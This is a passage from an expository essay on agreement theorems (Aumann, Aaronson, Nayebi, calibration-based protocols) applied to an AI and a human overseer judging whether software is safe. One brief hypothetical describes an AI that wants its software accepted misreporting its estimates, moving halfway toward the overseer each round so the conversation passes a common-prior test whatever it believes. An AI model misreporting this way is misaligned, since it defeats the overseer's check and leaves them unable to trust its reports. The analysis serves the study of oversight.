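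Failing the test proves that the two parties have no common prior, except in conversations that had zero probability of occurring, but passing shows only that some pair of people with a common prior could have produced the same numbers. The bigger difficulty for an overseer is that the test depends on whether an infinite sum is finite, which can be settled only by the whole endless conversation. Any finite part of it is compatible with a common prior, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also found for parties who take turns. For example, in a suitably contrived set of states, an AI and an overseer could share a prior even after the AI has said 90% and the overseer 10% a thousand times each.

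But the states would have to be very contrived, as the reasoning about a single learner shows. If the spliced record moves from 90% to 10%, the states still possible after the move have at most a ninth of the total probability of those possible before it, and the same is true of the move back. So under a common prior, the chance that the reports stay at 90% and 10% for five rounds is at most 1 in 9⁴, or 1 in 6,561. An overseer who sees this happen has strong evidence against a common prior, though not proof. It could also be that one party isn't updating on the other's reports at all, which is perhaps the likelier explanation when one of them is human.

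An overseer who knows the finite list of possible states and both parties' cells, as well as the numbers, can do better. Parties with a common prior must then reach agreement within a limited number of rounds, so a disagreement that lasts longer rules out a common prior.

Di Tillio and colleagues assume that reports are truthful because they suppose that both parties want to know whether the event is true and have no conflict of interest. A false report would then only spoil the information that the speaker receives in return. An AI that wants its software accepted may not care about that information. If it moved halfway towards the overseer's last number in every round, and the overseer stayed at 10%, the AI's reports would run 90%, 50%, 30%, 20% and so on. The gaps between its reports and the overseer's would add up to 1.6, and the conversation would pass the test whatever the AI believed.

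## Limits on communication and computation when the prior is shared

If the AI and the overseer share a prior and report honestly, they will eventually agree, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved. But the proof limits the length of their conversation only by the number of possible states, which may be enormous. They could also agree by telling each other everything they know, so the theorem is useful mainly when the overseer doesn't have time for that.

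*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004) examines how many messages the parties need to exchange and how much computation those messages require. Scott Aaronson had expected the answers to explain why even honest, rational people keep disagreeing, because reaching agreement would take too much communication. In a summer school talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) admitted that this intuition "wasn't even close to correct".

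### Agreement that is close enough

Exact agreement can be expensive. If each party holds n bits of evidence, they may have to exchange all 2n bits before their estimates match perfectly. Aaronson therefore asks for less. Two parties (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ:

Pr( |AI's estimate − overseer's estimate| > ε ) ≤ δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimates lie within ten percentage points of each other at least 95% of the time. Aaronson considers this approximate agreement more fundamental than exact agreement. The world would be very different if any two people could talk for an hour about the chance of a 30-centimetre rise in sea level by 2100 and come within 25 percentage points of each other three times out of four.

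The probability δ is the chance of a large gap under the common prior, meaning the chance both parties would have assigned before either saw any evidence. It may differ from how often large gaps occur in practice.

### The limit on the number of messages

In what Aaronson calls the standard protocol, the parties take turns announcing their current estimates, as they did in the nine-state conversation. He proves that they reach (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

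The proof tracks squared error, which is the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth, with "safe" counted as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. An estimate of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the software is safe and 0.81 if it isn't. The proof averages this error over all the states, weighting each by its prior probability.

When the AI announces an estimate, the overseer could simply adopt it. An overseer who ends up elsewhere does so because their own evidence adds something, and the improvement has an exact size:

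AI's average squared error − overseer's new average squared error = average of (overseer's new estimate − AI's estimate)²

To see why, take all the states in which the AI would announce 1/3. Weighted by prior probability, the software is safe in a third of them. The overseer's evidence divides these states into smaller groups, each with a different estimate, but the weighted average of the estimates is still 1/3 because dividing a set doesn't change its average. Using the groups' estimates instead of 1/3 lowers the expected squared error by exactly the variance of those estimates.

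If the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, its average square is at least δε². So each message that leaves the parties short of (ε, δ)-agreement reduces the error by at least that much. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. The starting error is in fact at most 1/4, as Aaronson mentions in his talk, because a party who ignores all evidence and reports the prior probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). This divides the limit by four. Later work derives the same bound from calibration, with no shared prior.

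The nine-state conversation shows the accounting at work. The averages below run over all nine states, although the true one was state 1.

| Estimate | Average squared error | Error removed by the last message |
|---|---|---|
| AI, before anyone speaks | 4/27 | |
| Overseer, after the AI's first report | 3/27 | 1/27 |
| AI, after the overseer's reply | 2/27 | 1/27 |
| Overseer, after the AI's second report | 2/27 | 0 |

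Once the parties agree, there is no gap between their estimates to drive further improvement, but an error of 2/27 remains because neither has evidence that distinguishes state 3, where the software is safe, from states 1 and 2. The estimates also improve only on average. In state 1 the software is unsafe, so the overseer's reply of 1/2 was further from the truth than the AI's 1/3.

The proof does not depend on the number of states, so the limit is the same however much evidence there is.

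| ε | δ | Limit 1/(δε²) | Limit with the ceiling of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

These are worst cases, and many conversations will end far sooner. But an overseer who needs precision to within a point will find little reassurance in the last row.

The amount of communication Aaronson's parties need does not depend on how much evidence they hold, because they have to match only each other. He remarks that whether their estimates "agree with external reality is irrelevant". In the extreme case of Alice and Bob with their dice, they agree without exchanging any messages and learn nothing. The amount of evidence matters much more in the usual problems of communication complexity, the branch of computer science that counts the bits two parties must exchange to compute something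 together. If the quantity in question is a random function of the AI's n bits and the overseer's n bits, they need to exchange on the order of n bits to estimate it to within 0.1 with high probability.

### What an efficient conversation looks like

Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers that she thinks it is 90%. If the two share a prior and trust each other, the fact about averages in the proof, which Aaronson credits to Hanson, implies that Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average, perhaps to 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Few human conversations work this way, and most people in Alice's place would hope to move Bob only to 10% or 15%.

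Neither party can predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. An overseer who has just said 10% should expect the AI's next report to average 10%, and so to fall below it at least some of the time. The estimates move randomly until they meet, and each large disagreement makes a large step likely. Aaronson says he has seen something like this among mathematicians, who argue furiously at a blackboard and five minutes later argue just as furiously for the opposite sides. Two people who move gradually towards each other by trading concessions are haggling, and so is an AI that always moves halfway to the overseer's last figure.

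In a second version of the protocol, the parties say only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of announcing exact numbers, so each message takes two bits. Each party compares their estimate with that of an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own, so both parties can work out his estimate. A party says "high" if their estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

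In the nine-state conversation with ε = 0.2, Charlie's estimate starts at 2/9. The AI's estimate is 1/3, so it says "high", which rules out states 7, 8 and 9 and raises Charlie's estimate to 1/3. The overseer's estimate is 1/2, so the overseer also says "high", and Charlie's estimate rises to 1/2. The AI's estimate is still 1/3, so it now says "low". That rules out state 4 and lowers both Charlie's and the overseer's estimates to 1/3, and the overseer says "medium". These four one-word messages convey as much as the exact fractions did.

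The coarse version works because two parties whose estimates are more than ε apart can't both be within ε/2 of Charlie's estimate. Whoever is further from it will say "high" or "low", which moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4, unless an earlier message has already closed the gap by moving someone's estimate. In either case, a squared error falls. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072, which he didn't try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, that allows up to about three million messages.

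The standard protocol can be slow. In Aaronson's example, the AI and the overseer each have a list of coin flips, and they estimate a quantity that rises or falls by 2ε depending on whether neighbouring flips on the two lists match. The AI's first report reveals its first flip. The overseer compares it with their own first flip and changes their estimate by 2ε. Their reply reveals that flip, which the AI compares with its second. Each message resolves one disagreement but creates another of the same size, and this continues for almost 1/ε² messages.

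Surprisingly, adding noise helps. If each party instead sends a single message containing its first several flips, and garbles each flip a little more than the one before, two messages are enough, because the last flips are so unreliable that it hardly matters where the list stops. For protocols in general, Aaronson could prove only that some problems require about log(1/ε) bits, so he left open how fast the best protocol could be.

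### When the prior is shared but wrong

The guarantee depends on the prior because δ is a probability measured under it. If the prior gives unusual inputs a 1% chance, the parties can meet a target of δ = 0.01 and still disagree about every unusual input, even if half of all inputs are actually unusual. Aaronson concedes that it seems difficult to prove anything in that case, because the true state could be one of a few that both parties consider extremely unlikely. He conjectures that for some problems, any protocol that brings the parties within ε of each other in every state must exchange on the order of n bits.

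Agreement also need not last. The parties may nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply after one more message. But each disagreement reduces their expected error, which is limited at the start and never increases, so at most 1/(δε²) messages in the whole conversation can leave them short of (ε, δ)-agreement.

### Reasoners who cannot do the calculation

A conversation of 250 messages is impractical if each message takes too long to compute. A description of n bits can distinguish up to 2ⁿ states, and the theorem assumes that both parties hold a probability for each state and revise all of them after every message. When n is 10,000, no computer could store that many probabilities.

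Hanson had already studied reasoners who fall short in this way, whom he called Bayesian wannabes. They lack the computing power to be Bayesians but can still make sense of what they would believe if they had it. In a 2003 paper, *For savvy Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, he proved that, under certain assumptions, two wannabes who agree to disagree about a question must also disagree about something that has the same value in every state of the world, such as the answer to a hard sum. No evidence about the world bears on that answer, so a difference in information can't explain their disagreement about it. An AI with the same prior and evidence as its overseer might therefore still disagree with them because one of the two has calculated badly.

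Aaronson points out that Hanson's theorem doesn't show how wannabes who agree on all such sums can reach agreement on the original question. It also isn't obvious what would count as success. Two parties who ignore their evidence and both say 1/3 agree at once, but only by luck, since one of them could have said 2/3 and stuck to it with equal justification. Aaronson wants agreement that follows a good-faith effort to reason as a Bayesian would.

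Aaronson's test of good faith uses a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees both sides' evidence and the full transcript and must guess whether the parties were perfect Bayesians or wannabes imitating them. The imitation succeeds if, whatever method the referee uses, the chance of the verdict "perfect Bayesians" differs between the two cases by no more than a tiny amount, such as 0.00001. Aaronson compares this with Alan Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking. If the wannabes pass, even an AI with unlimited power could not tell from the overseer's messages that the overseer had limited power. This standard is attractive for such an unequal pair, but no overseer could apply it, because doing so requires seeing the AI's evidence.

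### Sampling trees

Aaronson assumes that the wannabes can work out the answer to the question in any given state, and that they can draw random states from those that either party's initial evidence would leave open.

The wannabes can estimate by sampling, but small errors can then give them away. If the AI's exact estimate lies just above the line between "medium" and "high", a tiny sampling error can change the message, and the referee will notice. Aaronson therefore has everyone, including perfect Bayesians, add random noise of at most ε/40 to the number they announce. Two nearly equal estimates then produce nearly the same distribution of messages. The noise only doubles the limit on messages, to 2/(δε²).

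Before the conversation starts, the AI builds a tree of imagined states. It draws K states that its own evidence allows. For each of these, it draws K states that the overseer would consider possible if that state were the true one. For each of those, it draws K states that the AI would consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message in the conversation. The overseer builds a similar tree.

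The AI's first estimate is the average answer over the top level of its tree. When the overseer replies, the AI uses the levels below to estimate, for each top-level state, what the overseer would have thought and therefore how likely the reply was. It gives more weight to states that make the reply likely, and the new weighted average is its next estimate. The overseer does the same with the AI's messages.

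The trees have to be enormous. If the listener gave a message only a one-in-a-thousand chance, it takes about a thousand samples to find even one state in which the speaker would have sent it, and the same problem recurs at every level. With only 100 samples at each branch, a conversation of 16 messages would require about 10³² samples, and Aaronson's proof needs far more than 100 per branch.

### What "efficient" means here

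Computer scientists usually call a procedure efficient if the number of steps it takes doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the problem. This one easily meets that standard, because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on n. But that number rises exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). At ε = δ = 1/2, where the parties need only come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, Aaronson puts the number of uses of the two basic abilities at more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴, which has about 11,000 digits. At ε = δ = 0.1, his formula gives a number with about 30 billion digits.

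Aaronson acknowledges that this is impractical and offers two defences. First, the earliest workable algorithm for a problem is often absurdly slow until later researchers improve it, and he conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could shrink to 1/(δε²). Second, he made the task harder by assuming that his wannabes can't sample directly from the states that fit the conversation so far, which real reasoners presumably can to some extent. The second defence is better, because even with the smaller exponent and a base of only 2, the computation would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at ε = δ = 0.1.

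A human overseer would fail at the nested reasoning long before running out of samples. The tree for ε = δ = 1/2 is up to 16 levels deep, and each level is a thought about what the other party would think. Aaronson notes in his talk that people seldom reason reliably past three or four such levels. His evidence is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational would all say 0, but the best number to pick against ordinary people is about 20. The overseer also could not leave their half of the work to the AI, because they would then be trusting the AI to tell them what to conclude from its own reports.

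The overseer would also need to sample what the AI would consider possible in each imagined state. Aaronson calls this the one debatable assumption. He defends it by arguing that a full description of a state includes what both parties know in it, and that we do something similar whenever we try to guess what someone else is thinking. This defense is reasonable for two colleagues, but much less so for a person guessing at the beliefs of a system that has read more code than anyone could in a lifetime. Aaronson also leaves unresolved how a brain that stores n bits could survey all the possible states of two such brains.

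### Where Aaronson puts the blame

Aaronson finds that neither communication nor computation is a fundamental barrier to agreement, so he concludes that the common prior must be the weak point and calls the assumption "fundamentally misguided". He argues that genes can't be the source of a prior that every rational being ought to share, because it would also have to cover the experiences of a five-legged extraterrestrial. Mathematics might supply one, for instance by favouring whatever a short computer program can generate, but the probabilities would then depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Hanson asks why anybody should favour their own prior, and Aaronson replies that working out what you would believe with another person's prior is very different from adopting that belief.

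His argument is strong on communication but weak on computation, because the calculation would take 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps. A human and an AI could share a prior, exchange a few hundred honest messages and still disagree, because the human can't work out what the messages imply.

In June 2026, Aaronson gave a talk entitled "The Complexity of Agreement, with New Directions and Applications" at CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026), which marked fifty years of Aumann's theorem. A reader of *50 Years of Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, his blog post about the event, asked whether two people who had read his paper could just follow the steps and agree on the chance of rain. Aaronson replied that they could try, and that it would work if they met all the theorem's conditions, but he asked how often the reader thought that happened. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi, who also spoke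 at the workshop, has extended the analysis to parties whose priors differ.

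## A proposed guarantee without a common prior, and what it rests on

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives an upper limit on how many messages honest parties need to nearly agree, without assuming a common prior. If the limit holds, an overseer and an AI could start from quite different beliefs and know in advance roughly how long it would take them to nearly agree. Nayebi also proves lower limits and uses them to advise developers on what to align AI systems with.

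### The set-up

A group of N agents, some human and some AI, must agree about M objectives. An objective is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the true state. One example is whether the software is safe (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't), and another could be how well it protects users' privacy. Each objective has its own list of up to D possible states, and each agent has its own prior over them. As in Aumann's model, the agents know how everyone's cells are laid out and update by Bayes' rule.

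Nayebi calls the goal ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement. For every objective and every pair of agents, the two estimates must satisfy:

Pr( |AI's estimate − overseer's estimate| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

He connects this to how developers already train AI systems. The objectives correspond to qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the messages correspond to human raters' ratings and comparisons.

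Nayebi intends the model as a best case, with unlimited computing power, perfect message delivery and no misreporting. He reasons that if agreement is hard to reach even under these conditions, it can only be harder in practice. This reasoning works for lower limits on the difficulty, provided the hard cases resemble the tasks people care about. But proving an upper limit for perfect reasoners doesn't guarantee that it holds for imperfect ones.

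### The algorithm

The agents deal with one objective at a time. In each round, they announce their estimates, and each listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. A procedure then checks whether any single prior could have produced everyone's current posteriors. The agents repeat these rounds until the procedure finds such a prior, then treat it as their common prior and run Aaronson's protocol.

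This plan seems sensible at first glance. Hellman's eight-state example showed that people who began with different priors may now hold beliefs that fit a shared prior, and Aaronson's proof requires only that their current beliefs fit one.

To bound the length of the first stage, Nayebi argues that as long as two agents disagree, some agent will hear a surprising message and split one of their cells within about N messages, even if the agents sit in a ring and can talk only to their neighbours. He then extends Hellman's result that a limited number of splits always produces a common prior. With about ND splits at N messages each, the first stage takes on the order of N²D messages.

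The second stage uses Aaronson's limit for groups, which is of order N³/(ε²δ²) when the agents sit in a ring. Nayebi wants all the pairs to agree at once, so he allows each pair a failure probability of only δ/N², which raises N³ to N⁷. Dividing δ again among M objectives, and repeating the procedure for each, gives Theorem 1:

number of messages = O( MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) )

The O means "up to some constant factor". For one objective and two agents, the limit is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). Nayebi shows that this limit stays the same if the agents say only "high", "medium" or "low".

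Suppose the software has twenty components, each of which may or may not work. That makes 2²⁰ states, or 1,048,576. With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so finding a common prior accounts for about 99% of the total. At one message per second, and taking the constant to be 1, the conversation lasts twelve days. With thirty components it lasts 34 years. Aaronson's limit for parties who share a prior does not depend on D, so the dependence on D seems to come from not sharing one. Nayebi acknowledges that needing a number of messages proportional to D is impractical when the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

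### A disagreement that no message can end

The step about surprising messages holds if the parties share a prior. If nothing they could announce would surprise anyone, their opinions are already common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal. Without a common prior, the theorem doesn't apply, and two agents can disagree without either ever being surprised.

The two-state example, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and no private evidence, is such a case because neither party's announcement rules anything out. No single prior yields both 90% and 10%, so the check for a common prior fails after every round and the algorithm never leaves its first stage. But Theorem 1 implies that they would agree within on the order of 10,000 messages for ε = δ = 0.1.

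More elaborate messages would not help. In this model, what an honest party says can depend only on which cell it is in. Each party here has a single cell containing both states, so the AI would say the same thing whether the software was safe or unsafe.

The theorem as stated is therefore false for this case. Nayebi's lemma about common priors allows for exceptions that have zero probability, but this case does not qualify, because any two different priors produce the same deadlock when neither party has evidence. An extra assumption could exclude such cases, but the paper does not state one. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, the first version of the same work, explicitly promises a common prior "with high probability" however far apart the parties begin. The extended version of July 2025 sets out the assumptions in an appendix but adds none that would exclude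 these cases.

The surprise step can also fail when the parties have evidence. Suppose the AI knows which of two operating systems it wrote the program for, and the overseer knows which one the company's computers run. The program is safe if the two match. The AI thinks a match is 90% likely whichever system it wrote for, and the overseer thinks it is 10% likely whichever system the company uses. They can repeat these estimates forever without agreeing. If the AI named the operating system it wrote for, the overseer would know at once whether the program is safe. Nayebi allows messages other than estimates, so a better choice of message would make the argument work here, though not in the two-state example.

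### Where the common prior comes from

Hellman counted splits rather than messages. He suggested that his result might justify starting the analysis of a situation after the players "have received sufficient signals". A signal in this sense brings in evidence from the world, such as a new test result. A message only passes on evidence that somebody already has, so once the parties have shared all of it, messages cannot split any more cells.

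The partition condition that Hellman found with Dov Samet shows how much splitting would be enough. Suppose you can step from one state to another if some party cannot tell the two apart. The layout of cells is connected if such steps link every state to every other. It is tight if there is only one route between any two states, so that removing any link would break the layout in two.

A three-state example shows how this works. The AI's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, and the overseer's are {1} and {2, 3}. The only route from state 1 to state 3 runs through state 2. Suppose the AI, in cell {1, 2}, considers state 2 nine times as likely as state 1, and the overseer, in cell {2, 3}, considers state 2 nine times as likely as state 3. To build a common prior, we use the AI's ratio for states 1 and 2 and the overseer's for states 2 and 3. The weights are 1 : 9 : 1, so the prior is 1/11, 9/11, 1/11.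 Any other ratios would also work, because each comes from only one party and nothing can contradict it.

When two routes connect the same two states, the ratios along them can conflict. Hellman and Samet's "canonical equalities" require both routes to give the same result. The shortest pair of routes arises when neither party can tell two states apart. Each party then has its own ratio for how likely one state is compared with the other, and the two ratios may differ, as 9:1 and 1:9 do in the two-state example.

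So in a tight layout there can be no two states that both parties confuse. If the AI and the overseer put their evidence together, they would know exactly which state was true. Nothing has reconciled their priors. The priors have stopped mattering because the evidence leaves them nothing to decide. (A common prior can exist in a looser layout, as it does in Hellman's eight-state example, but only if the parties' beliefs happen to match, and almost no combination of beliefs does.)

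This makes the first stage of the algorithm look needlessly complicated. If the pooled evidence identifies the state, the parties can just tell each other what they have seen. With 2²⁰ states, a party has at most 2²⁰ cells and can name the one it is in with 20 bits. Forty bits in total would then be enough, while Theorem 1 allows a million messages. If the pooled evidence does not identify the state, the parties may still disagree after telling each other everything. Only new evidence can help then, so an overseer should count tests rather than messages.

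The algorithm instructs the agents to adopt the prior it constructs, but only once that prior fits what they already believe. Telling both parties to compromise, for example by moving the AI from 90% and the overseer from 10% to 50% without any evidence, would be bargaining.

### Whose probability is 1 − δ?

When two parties share a prior, "with probability 1 − δ" has a clear meaning. Nayebi's parties have different priors, and his definition of agreement does not specify which prior the probability is taken under. His proof relies on Aaronson's theorem for the second stage, so the probability it establishes is under the constructed prior, which may not be anyone's actual prior.

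In the three-state layout, suppose the AI's priors for the states are 1%, 9% and 90%, and the overseer's are 90%, 9% and 1%. These priors produce the ratios used above. The software is safe only in state 2.

| True state | AI's prior | Overseer's prior | Constructed prior | AI's estimate of "safe" | Overseer's estimate of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
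| 3 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 90% |

Both parties thought state 2 unlikely, but the constructed prior gives it a probability of 82%. Their estimates match exactly in that state, so under the constructed prior they meet a target of δ = 0.2 before they communicate. But under both the AI's own prior and the overseer's, there was a 91% chance that their estimates would be 90 points apart.

A short exchange would settle this case, since the pooled evidence identifies the state, but a protocol designed only to reach the stated target need not continue. An overseer would presumably want to know how often large gaps arise in practice, and they can't learn that from any of the three priors in the table.

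### The lower limits

Nayebi's other main results are lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange to agree. Each bound holds for some choice of objectives, states and priors. In the table, ν is the prior distance, which is at most 1 in these results.

| Result | Bits required, at least of order | Protocols covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | MN² log(1/ε) | All |
| Proposition 2 | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) | "Smooth" ones, which leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were |
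| Proposition 3 | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) | Ones that reach a common prior through the canonical equalities, in a tight and connected layout, with a cap on how much each bit can convey |

Proposition 2 hardly improves on Proposition 1. At ε = 0.1, the base-2 logarithm is already 3.3, and ν adds at most 1.

Only Proposition 3 contains D, and Nayebi relies on it to describe his upper and lower limits as closely matched for this class of protocols. The cap on each bit is severe. A message of b bits may be at most βᵇ times as likely in one state as in another, where β is a fixed number. Nayebi considers this natural because people and machines usually revise their beliefs a little at a time. But a party who names its cell breaks the rule, since that message has zero probability in every other cell. A party also breaks it by announcing an exact estimate if it would have announced a different one in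 another state.

The proposition therefore covers agents who hint at what they have seen, but not agents who state it directly. In a tight layout, stating it directly would let the AI and the overseer identify the state among 2²⁰ with the same forty bits as before. The factor of D reflects the extra communication that hinting requires, and is not evidence that parties with different priors must talk for a time proportional to the number of states.

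The factor N² has a different weakness. The proofs in the July 2025 version count the roughly log(1/ε) bits that two parties may need separately for every pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows as N². But one message can serve many pairs, so this count does not show that the total number of bits must grow as N². Proposition 1 is trivially true in one sense, because parties in the two-state example would need infinitely many bits, but that does not justify the N² growth either.

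Suppose 100 agents each hold a private number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average to within 0.01. Counting 6.6 bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives about 33,000 bits. But the agents can use far fewer by passing a running total around a ring. Each agent rounds its number to two decimal places, adds it to the total and passes the total on. The final total then goes around the ring again so that every agent can compute the same average. This takes 198 messages of 14 bits, or 2,772 bits, and the number of bits grows only slightly faster than the number of agents. Some other problem may require N² log(1/ε) bits, but adding up the pairs does not prove that.

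This matters for a company that wants hundreds of people and AI systems to agree, because the quadratic growth in communication may come only from a poor way of organising the conversation. It doesn't affect a single overseer and a single AI, who form just one pair.

### Agents with limited computing power

Nayebi also considers agents who must estimate by sampling, like Aaronson's wannabes. They need much the same two abilities, computing the objective's value in any given state and drawing random states from any other agent's prior. He counts human and AI time separately because asking a person usually costs more than asking a machine.

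The first ability is a lot to ask of an overseer. Nayebi defends it by noting that people can often check a result without specifying every step that led to it. A complete description of what a program does may well be enough for an expert to judge whether it is safe. But oversight is hardest when the AI is more capable than the overseer, and in that case Nayebi assumes the overseer has judgement that they lack.

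The time required grows exponentially with D and with the number of agents. Since D may grow exponentially with the number of facts that describe the situation, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of facts. Even a shared prior doesn't make the calculation feasible. For two agents with a common prior, one objective, and the very loose targets ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi estimates that agents who pass a version of Aaronson's referee test would use the two abilities about 10 to the power 10^13.28 times. That number has about 19 trillion digits, compared with about 11,000 for Aaronson's figure at the same ε and δ.

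These are upper limits for one kind of procedure, and a better one might need far less. Still, it is hard to see why Nayebi concludes that real agents with limited rationality, memory and understanding of each other can "degrade gracefully rather than catastrophically".

### States too rare to sample

Proposition 5 gives a lower limit on the number of samples the procedure needs. Two agents' priors may differ only in how much probability they give to one rare state, and the priors look identical until someone draws that state. If the difference is ν, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin to talk. For a state with a probability of one in a million, three million samples give a 95% chance of seeing it.

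Nayebi then lets the needle's probability shrink as e⁻ᴰ, which makes the number of samples exponential in D. With twenty states, this is about 485 million samples. The difficulty comes from the small probability, not from the number of states. Two states would be just as hard if one had a probability of two in a billion.

Missing the needle also need not prevent ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement. A state that rare can shift an average over all the states only slightly, and any disagreement confined to it falls well within a δ of 0.01. The samples are necessary because the procedure requires finding a common prior first. The result is still worrying because the overlooked state may be the one in which the software does serious damage.

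Nayebi concludes from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking means that an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. He argues persuasively that finite samples will always miss some rare, harmful states when there are many of them. But reward hacking also requires the AI to reach one of those states and gain by it. Proposition 5 shows that two honest agents can overlook such states, but it does not show that an AI will exploit them.

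### Few objectives and dangerous cases

Because reaching agreement takes more work as M grows, Nayebi's main practical advice is that people should not try to encode all human values in an AI, and should first agree on a short list. In separate work he proposes a small set of values for corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

The growth in M is better justified than the growth in N², because unrelated objectives do need separate information. For two parties, however, the minimum is small, at about 6,600 bits (less than a kilobyte) for a thousand objectives at ε = 0.01. Nayebi's warning matters only if the list of values is exponentially long, or if each value takes far more than the minimum to settle. An overseer would lose patience with a thousand objectives long before the messages became too long to send, so a short list is probably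 wise anyway. Nayebi also hopes that his limits can help set thresholds for regulation, but they don't yet supply usable numbers, because the constants are unspecified and the examples are worst cases.

His other advice is to concentrate on states where a mistake would be dangerous, rather than aim to cover all states equally. He suggests searching deliberately for bad cases and setting a separate ε and δ for each dangerous group. This addresses the weakness of Aaronson's guarantee on unusual inputs. If the overseer demands δ = 0.01 among those inputs alone, success on ordinary inputs can no longer make up for failures there.

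It also greatly reduces the number of samples needed, whether or not Theorem 1 can be repaired. Suppose a fault affects one input in a million overall but one in a hundred of those that involve, say, corrupted files. If someone thinks to test corrupted files separately, three hundred samples of them give the same 95% chance of finding the fault as three million samples of all inputs.

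## Calibration against outcomes in place of a shared prior

An overseer who has worked with an AI for some time has a record of what each of them predicted and what then happened. None of the theorems discussed so far uses it. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves an agreement theorem that relies on such a record instead of a shared prior. The theorem requires only that the parties' reports match the outcomes on average, in a sense that anyone with the record can check. The parties can start from any beliefs and don't have to reason like Bayesians.

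The main example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor should therefore sometimes overrule the model, even if it is more accurate on average. An overseer of software is in much the same position if the AI has seen the test results and the overseer knows how the company will use the program.

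### The daily loop

Each day brings one new case. The AI sees one set of facts about it and the overseer sees another, perhaps overlapping, set. The AI reports a probability that the program is safe, the overseer replies with their own, and they take turns until one report comes within ε of the report before it. The conversation then ends and both learn the outcome, which counts as 1 if the program was safe and 0 if it wasn't. On the next day they start on a new program, and both may use everything in the record so far. ("Day" is only a name for a case, so a busy overseer could get through several before lunch.)

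Collina and colleagues assume nothing about where the cases come from. The programs may get steadily harder, or an adversary who has read the whole record may choose each new program.

### Calibration and conversation calibration

A party is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p. If a calibrated overseer gives the day's program a 60% chance of being safe on each of a hundred days, about sixty of those programs should turn out to be safe.

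Calibration is a weak requirement. If 60% of all programs are safe, an overseer who gives every program a 60% chance of being safe, without opening any files, is perfectly calibrated. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in their tutorial *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, also point out that calibration protects only people who have no information beyond the forecast. Someone who has other evidence may do better by departing from a calibrated forecast.

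Conversation calibration asks for more. A party's reports must still be calibrated after we sort the cases by the other party's most recent report. For the overseer this means that in every round, and for every pair of reports:

average outcome, given that the AI just reported q and the overseer replied p = p

Suppose the overseer replied 60% to the AI's first report on a hundred days, and the record of those days looks like this:

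| AI's report | Overseer's reply | Programs | Safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| 30% | 60% | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Either | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The bottom row shows that the overseer is calibrated. The other two rows show that the overseer isn't conversation calibrated, because the AI's reports contain information the overseer isn't using. The overseer could fix this by replying 84% whenever the AI reports 90%, and 36% whenever it reports 30%. The AI isn't calibrated, since its 90% should have been 84%, but the overseer can still be conversation calibrated.

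A perfect Bayesian's reports would be right on average given the entire conversation, but it would be hopeless to demand this of ordinary reasoners. If we sort reports into ten ranges, there are 100,000 possible conversations of five reports, and most would never occur often enough to check. Conversation calibration uses only the latest two reports, which gives a hundred combinations per round.

### The squared gap

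The proof needs one fact about a conversation-calibrated reply. Take all the days on which the AI reported q and the overseer replied p, and write y for the outcome. Some algebra gives:

average of (q − y)² − average of (p − y)² = (q − p) × (q + p − 2 × average of y)

If the overseer is conversation calibrated, the average of y on these days is p, and the right-hand side becomes (q − p)². The overseer's squared error is therefore lower than the AI's by the square of the gap between their reports.

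In the table, the AI's 90% has an average squared error of 0.138 over its fifty programs. A reply of 84% would have had an error of 0.1344, which is lower by 0.0036, the square of the 0.06 gap between the two forecasts. The reply of 36% improves on the AI's 30% by the same amount. The overseer who always said 60% was calibrated but had an error of 0.24, compared with the AI's average of 0.186, and so would have done better to copy the AI.

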